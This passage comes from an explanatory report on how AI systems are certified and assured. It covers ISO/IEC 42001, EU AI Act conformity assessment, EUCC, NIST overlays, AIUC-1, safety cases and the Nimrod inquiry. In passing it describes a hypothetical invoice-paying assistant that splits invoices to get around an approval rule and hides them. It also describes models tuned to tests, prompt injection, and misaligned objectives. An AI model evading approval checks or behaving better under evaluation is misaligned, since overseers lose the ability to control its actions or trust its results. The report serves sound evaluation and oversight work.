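| Repeat checks | A second laboratory can send the same requests and should get the same results. | Two honest laboratories may disagree about whether a summary is misleading. |
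| Pay for accuracy | The scheme can plant flaws and count how many a laboratory finds. | Nobody knows the model's true rate of misbehaviour, and planted misbehaviour may be easier to find than the real kind. |
| Published reports | The vendor can publish the code and tests with little loss. | Developers can train later models on published test questions. |
| Withdrawal | Customers can go back to paying by hand until the vendor fixes the flaw. | The developer may have replaced the model before the authority decides. |

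Another argument for certifying architecture is that the evaluator premise is easier to satisfy for a small program, because more people can evaluate it and anyone can repeat the evaluation.

Developers can also tune a system to the test, even if the system cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use. Gujarat's factories knew the dates of their audits in advance and could run their pollution controls harder on those days. Similarly, an AI developer can train a model on questions like the evaluator's, or submit a better-behaved version than the one its customers use. The developer may do this without meaning to deceive, by choosing whichever version scores best on a well-known test.

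Evaluators can copy Rahaman and colleagues and buy access as ordinary customers, under a name the developer doesn't know, so that they test the version on sale. They can also write new test cases for each round and compare the results on new and old cases. Suppose the assistant's model passes the test on all 3,000 old contract summaries, but 12 of 1,000 new summaries are misleading. If the new contracts are no harder, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the evaluators should disregard the old result.

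Evaluators who test through ordinary accounts learn nothing about the training data, the weights or models that the company uses only internally, so they need a legal right of access to these. In Gujarat, a factory that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity. Even so, about 30% of the factories in the trial filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty ones were among them. The AI developers with the most to hide would have the same reason to refuse an evaluation, so a scheme should publicly name those that do and treat their systems as having failed.

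## What today's AI certificates attest

An AI vendor can already display several kinds of certificate, and the word "certified" covers very different examinations. Assessors of the invoice-paying assistant could examine:

- the organisation, for instance whether somebody at the vendor is responsible for AI risks and reviews them;
- the development process, such as whether the vendor documented its training data and tested the assistant before release;
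- the system's behaviour, for example how often its contract summaries mislead people;
- its architecture, including whether the model can reach the bank without going through the payment program.

The best-known AI certificate concerns the organisation. European law will soon add assessments that focus on the development process. Work on certifying architecture is the least advanced. The AI protection profile, for example, is still a proposal.

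### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, assesses their risks, chooses controls, audits itself and has its managers review the results. An outside certification body then reads the policies, interviews staff and samples records to check whether the organisation does these things. Certificates usually run for three years, with a shorter audit every year.

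Suppose a manager at the assistant's vendor lists invoice splitting as a risk, rates it as unlikely, signs to accept it on the company's behalf and sets a review date. The auditor finds the entry, the signature and the later review, so the vendor conforms to the standard even though the assistant still splits invoices. The auditor could object that the manager had no basis for the rating, but the standard sets no limit on how often an assistant may get around an approval rule.

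*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) makes the same distinction between a management standard and a technical specification for a particular system. The certificate still has some value to a buyer, because a vendor that records and investigates complaints is more likely to discover the splitting. It also remains accurate when the vendor replaces the model, but only because it never depended on how the model behaved.

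### Who assesses a high-risk system

The EU's AI Act regulates individual systems and places its heaviest duties on high-risk ones, such as those used in critical infrastructure, hiring or law enforcement. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually its developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. An assistant that only reads email and pays invoices would probably not be high-risk, but one that also ranked job applicants would be.

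Providers don't have to do this yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They cited delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that will supervise the work.

The European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated text of the rule on assessments, specifies who must do them. In some cases it must be a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to do this.

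| Type of system | Who assesses it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, including emotion recognition | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers, if the provider has fully applied European standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under those laws | 2 August 2028 |

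For most of the listed uses, then, no outsider examines the system before it goes on sale. This rule is looser than EUCC's, which forbids vendors to assess their own products. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether enough notified bodies exist.

A provider that assesses itself follows a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the legal text, which requires the provider to verify that its quality management system meets the Act, examine its technical documentation, and verify that it developed the system as the documentation describes. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity. Authorities can investigate afterwards, but at the time of purchase a buyer has only the provider's declaration to rely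 on.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the provider's training and testing data. It can demand more tests, and must run its own if it is not satisfied with the provider's. It can examine the trained model and its weights only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It can still test the finished system without seeing the weights, which makes this restriction less important.

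The provider may choose any notified body, but must declare that it has not made the same application to another. This prevents it from applying to two at once and using the more favorable result, though it can still choose the one with the most lenient reputation. The Digital Omnibus changes this for some systems whose provider also made the general-purpose model inside them. For these systems, the EU's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment, and the Commission delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw it. This resembles the arrangement in Gujarat, where auditors were also assigned, except that the provider still pays the notified body directly instead of through a common fund.

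A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, changes that the provider specified in advance do not count as substantial. The FDA's change control plans work in a similar way.

Providers can also avoid the assessment for a time by selling early. If at least one unit of a given type and model was lawfully on the market before the start date, the provider may keep selling identical units without certification until the design changes significantly. The rule protects manufacturers from having to withdraw existing products, but it also gives them a reason to keep old designs unchanged.

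### Presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't give a figure. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request, and the Commission decides whether to list them in the EU's Official Journal.

A provider that follows a listed standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a public authority then has to prove that the system does not comply. Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to requirements in the Act, and the presumption covers only those requirements. The presumption adds no evidence that a system is safe, and if a standard leaves out an important harm, it makes it harder for an authority to act on that harm.

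The Commission asked for standards in ten areas in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. They have finished only one standard, EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft), which covers quality management. They adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October when it was listed in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, and the standards for the remaining areas were still in development that month.

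The goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system in the Act, so the Commission did not simply adopt that standard. EN 18286 focuses on legal compliance and sets requirements for providers on governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

EN 18286 mainly helps providers comply with Article 17, the part of the Act on quality management, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates its effect in saying "This standard changes everything." A provider of a hiring system could follow the standard perfectly and still have to show by other means that the system is accurate, that people can oversee it and that outsiders cannot tamper with it. The standard would ensure that the provider has a procedure for testing accuracy, but somebody else would have to decide how accurate the system must be.

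That decision falls largely to the committee drafting the other standards. Experts from industry, academia and civil society join it through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend but do not draft. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, reports that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make this work more transparent. Her request concerns the requirements premise, because outsiders who cannot follow the drafting will find it hard to tell whether a harm was left out as unimportant or as inconvenient.

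### A system that its makers certified

Autischer and colleagues tried self-certification on a real system before the standards existed. The system belongs to RIOT, an art installation in which a visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face. A trained model classifies the expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film's story changes accordingly. The original software was no longer maintained, and the researchers rebuilt it so that they could fix any problems they found.

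The researchers used the AI Assessment Catalogue, a long structured questionnaire from the Fraunhofer research organisation. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They assessed reliability and fairness but did not have time for the other dimensions they had rated as medium risk.

The rebuilt model chose the right emotion in about 54% of the test photographs. Its documentation gave only this kind of accuracy figure, which looks mediocre but is much better than the 25% expected from guessing. Further tests showed that the model's average confidence in its choices was only 27%. The researchers also measured entropy, which is 0 when a model puts all its confidence in one answer and highest when it spreads its confidence equally. With four emotions the maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39, and the model scored 1.38.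 It was spreading its confidence almost equally across the four emotions, which nobody could have learned from the accuracy figure.

The researchers also found that they could not assess fairness, because the photographs were not labelled by age, sex or race. They used software to add labels and found that most of the faces were white and middle-aged. They then built a larger model, trained it on more photographs, and included simulated headscarves, caps and poor lighting.

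| | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Entropy (maximum 1.39) | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Unknown | 70% and 66% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | Unknown | 70%, 67% and 62% |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Unknown | 46% |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the improved model satisfied the catalogue for both dimensions. The exercise did some good, because it made them look for problems that the old documentation had hidden. The gain in accuracy is less certain than it appears, because they tested the two models on different sets of photographs.

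Their verdict on reliability is also questionable. They treated the rise in confidence as an improvement, but a dependable model should be about as confident as it is accurate. If the figures for the improved model are averages over the same photographs, it is now overconfident by about ten percentage points, whereas the original was underconfident. An assessor who checked only whether confidence had risen would miss this overconfidence.

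The result for older people shows how much freedom self-assessors have. The researchers had set a minimum overall accuracy of 60% for the model, but it reached only 46% for people aged 70 or over. They could not find more photographs of older faces and reasoned that older people were not the installation's main audience, so they left the gap and passed the model on fairness. They reported this openly and wrote that the gap would have to be closed before the model could be certified for other uses. The decision is defensible for an art installation, but the people who had built the model also decided which of its failures mattered. A company with a product to sell might have made the same decision and reported less.

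Four of the six dimensions remained unchecked, as did the link between expressions and feelings. The tests measured how often the model's output matched the labels on photographs. A visitor whose face matches the label "fear" may be squinting at the screen rather than feeling afraid.

The certificate would have no legal force under the AI Act, because the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard. If the Act's duties applied today, the researchers would need a notified body to assess this system and could not do it themselves. Emotion recognition falls in the biometric category, where providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards, and most of those standards do not exist yet.

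### ENISA and the Cybersecurity Act

The EU also has a framework for certifying cybersecurity, under which ENISA drafts schemes such as EUCC. EUCC still lacks protection profiles and components for AI, so a laboratory can certify an AI product under it only for conventional security functions.

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act and named the "stalled implementation" of this framework as one of four problems to solve. It wants ENISA to deliver schemes faster, maintain them better and work more openly. It also wants to let schemes certify an organisation's "cyber posture", meaning how well the whole organisation protects itself. Certification would remain voluntary.

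Certifying organisations would save effort for companies subject to several cybersecurity laws. It would also move part of the EU framework closer to ISO/IEC 42001 and further from examining products. A company with an excellent cyber posture could still sell an assistant whose model has a second route to the bank.

The Digital Omnibus provides another way to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. A high-risk system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the AI Act's requirement to the extent that its declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers it. This spares providers a second assessment. The equivalence applies only to cybersecurity, and a model that hides split invoices without an attacker's help may not be a cybersecurity problem at all.

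### Control overlays and agent standards in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, writes guidance for AI security but does not certify products against it. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing control overlays for five cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, teams of agents, and AI developers. An overlay selects security controls from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue that federal agencies must use, and adapts them to a particular purpose.

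Some of these controls concern architecture. The catalogue already contains the principle of least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions it needs. An overlay for single agents could turn this into a rule that any model reading outside email must not hold bank credentials.

Federal agencies' use of the catalogue also has an advantage over a product certificate, because the agency assesses the controls in the system as installed and a senior official then accepts the remaining risk on the agency's behalf. Willis Ware proposed much the same in 1970. A private company can use an overlay too, but nobody has to check whether it did so properly.

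NIST has also begun work on standards for agents. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked the public how to secure agents against three kinds of risk: hostile data such as prompt injections, models that have been tampered with, and models that cause harm without any attacker, for instance by pursuing misaligned objectives. A month later it started an initiative on agent standards, including research into how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are authorised to do. The request for comments treats misalignment as a security problem. If a later standard did the same, its users could not assume misalignment away, the way the short protection profile did with A.MODEL.

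### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Accredited auditors review the vendor's policies and safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. A certificate lasts a year. To keep it, the vendor must have the agent tested at least every three months.

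Of the certificates described here, this one comes closest to a test of what an agent does. For the invoice-paying assistant, testers could send forged invoices and hidden instructions and count how often it acted on them. The standard also requires vendors to restrict unsafe tool calls, which the payment program would help them do.

Quarterly tests are frequent by the standards of certification, but a vendor that updates its system weekly would release 13 versions in a quarter, and the testers might examine only one of them.

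The connection with insurance could keep the assessments honest, because an insurer that pays when a certified agent fails has reason to want strict tests, as the founders of Underwriters' Laboratories did. The incentive is weaker if other insurers bear most of the losses while the company earns money from each certificate.

### Comparing the certificates

The table lists the premises that each assessment leaves untested for a harm such as a payment to a fraudster or a misleading summary.

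| Scheme | Object | Evidence | Who checks | How long it lasts | Premises left untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation | Policies, records and interviews | An outside certification body | Three years, with yearly audits | Requirements, product and conditions |
| AI Act, internal control | One system and its development process | The provider's own documents and tests | The provider | Until a substantial modification | Requirements and evaluator |
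| AI Act, notified body | One system and its development process | Documents and data; further tests if needed | A notified body | At most four years for biometric systems and five for products | Requirements |
| Fraunhofer catalogue, as Autischer and colleagues used it | Two dimensions of one model | Tests on photographs | The model's developers | No fixed term | Requirements, conditions and evaluator |
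| EUCC, for an AI product | One version of a product | Design documents, tests and attacks | A laboratory and a certification body | Up to five years | Requirements; conditions at the customer's site |
| NIST overlays, in a federal agency | Security controls of an installed system | Configuration, records and tests | The agency or its assessor | Subject to continuing review | Requirements |
| AIUC-1 | One agent and the vendor's safeguards | Documents and attacks on the agent | An accredited auditor | One year, with quarterly tests | Requirements; conditions between tests |

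The requirements premise appears in every row because assessors take the list of requirements as given. Two other approaches start from a claim about the risk and set out what evidence would support it.

### Principles-based assurance

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, ran the British Common Criteria scheme until it stopped issuing certificates in 2019. The NCSC then developed what it calls principles-based assurance, which replaces a fixed list of tests with broad principles for how a vendor should design and build a product, and maintain it once customers are using it.

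Each principle leads to a set of claims, and each claim needs an argument and evidence. For the assistant, one principle might be that a single failure should not expose the customer to serious loss. The vendor could claim that a deceived model cannot empty the bank account, explain how the payment program prevents this, and supply the program's code and test results. Another vendor could support the same claim with a different design. The NCSC has begun to approve private test facilities that examine products this way.

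The approach suits AI because nobody has to wait for a detailed standard, and a vendor with a better design doesn't have to copy an older one. Its weakness is that assessors can judge inconsistently, which led the US scheme to give up assurance levels. It also takes more skill to apply than a checklist, and few people have that skill with trained models.

### Safety cases

A safety case makes the same kind of argument for a whole system in its actual setting. The British defence standard on safety cases describes one as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". A safety case therefore has to include an argument for the conditions premise. Safety cases became compulsory for British offshore platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988. Railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft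 use them too.

A safety case for the assistant might begin with the claim that the company will not pay a fraudster more than 5,000 euros in a day. The author divides this into smaller claims until each has evidence that directly supports it:

1. Every payment goes through the payment program. The evidence is a list of who and what holds bank credentials at this company.
2. The program enforces the daily limit. The evidence is a proof about the design, a review of the code and the results of tests.
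3. Nobody can raise the limit without the finance director's consent. The evidence is the system's access rights and a record of past changes.

To claim that no fraudster gets paid at all, the author would also have to show that the supplier list is genuine. The evidence might be that staff telephone a supplier before changing its bank details. A critical reader would ask where staff get the number, because a number from the fraudster's own email would be useless. The short protection profile doesn't include that question because it assumes that staff are competent and honest.

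Researchers have started to adapt the method to advanced AI. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, distinguishes four arguments a developer could make: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would not try to, even though it could, or AI advisers that have earned trust judge it safe. An argument from architecture is of the second kind. The third depends on the trained model, and a safety case offers no better evidence for it than a certificate does, though it makes the lack of evidence easier to see.

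### The Nimrod

A safety case can also hide a gap. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. Engineers had created the danger years earlier through the original design and later modifications.

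BAE Systems, the Ministry of Defence and the technology company QinetiQ had produced a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to find hazards of this kind. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". When BAE Systems presented its part as complete, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had not read the reports it was supposed to check.

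He traced much of this to an assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for about 30 years. People who believed that saw the safety case as paperwork to confirm it. An AI developer whose assistant has served many customers without a known disaster could easily write a safety case in the same spirit.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages this, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to collect evidence in favour and overlook evidence against it. She recommended looking for ways the system could cause harm. A separate team could try to write the most convincing case that the assistant will pay a fraudster, and the vendor would have to answer each point.

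Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod shows only what happens when people do them badly. Haddon-Cave largely agreed. He concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss, and he did not recommend abolishing the method. He wanted shorter documents, written with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and suggested calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the aircraft was safe. Someone with enough knowledge and independence still has to read the argument and be able to reject it. A small company that buys an email assistant has no such person, so it would have to rely on an outside reviewer, much as it now relies on a laboratory.
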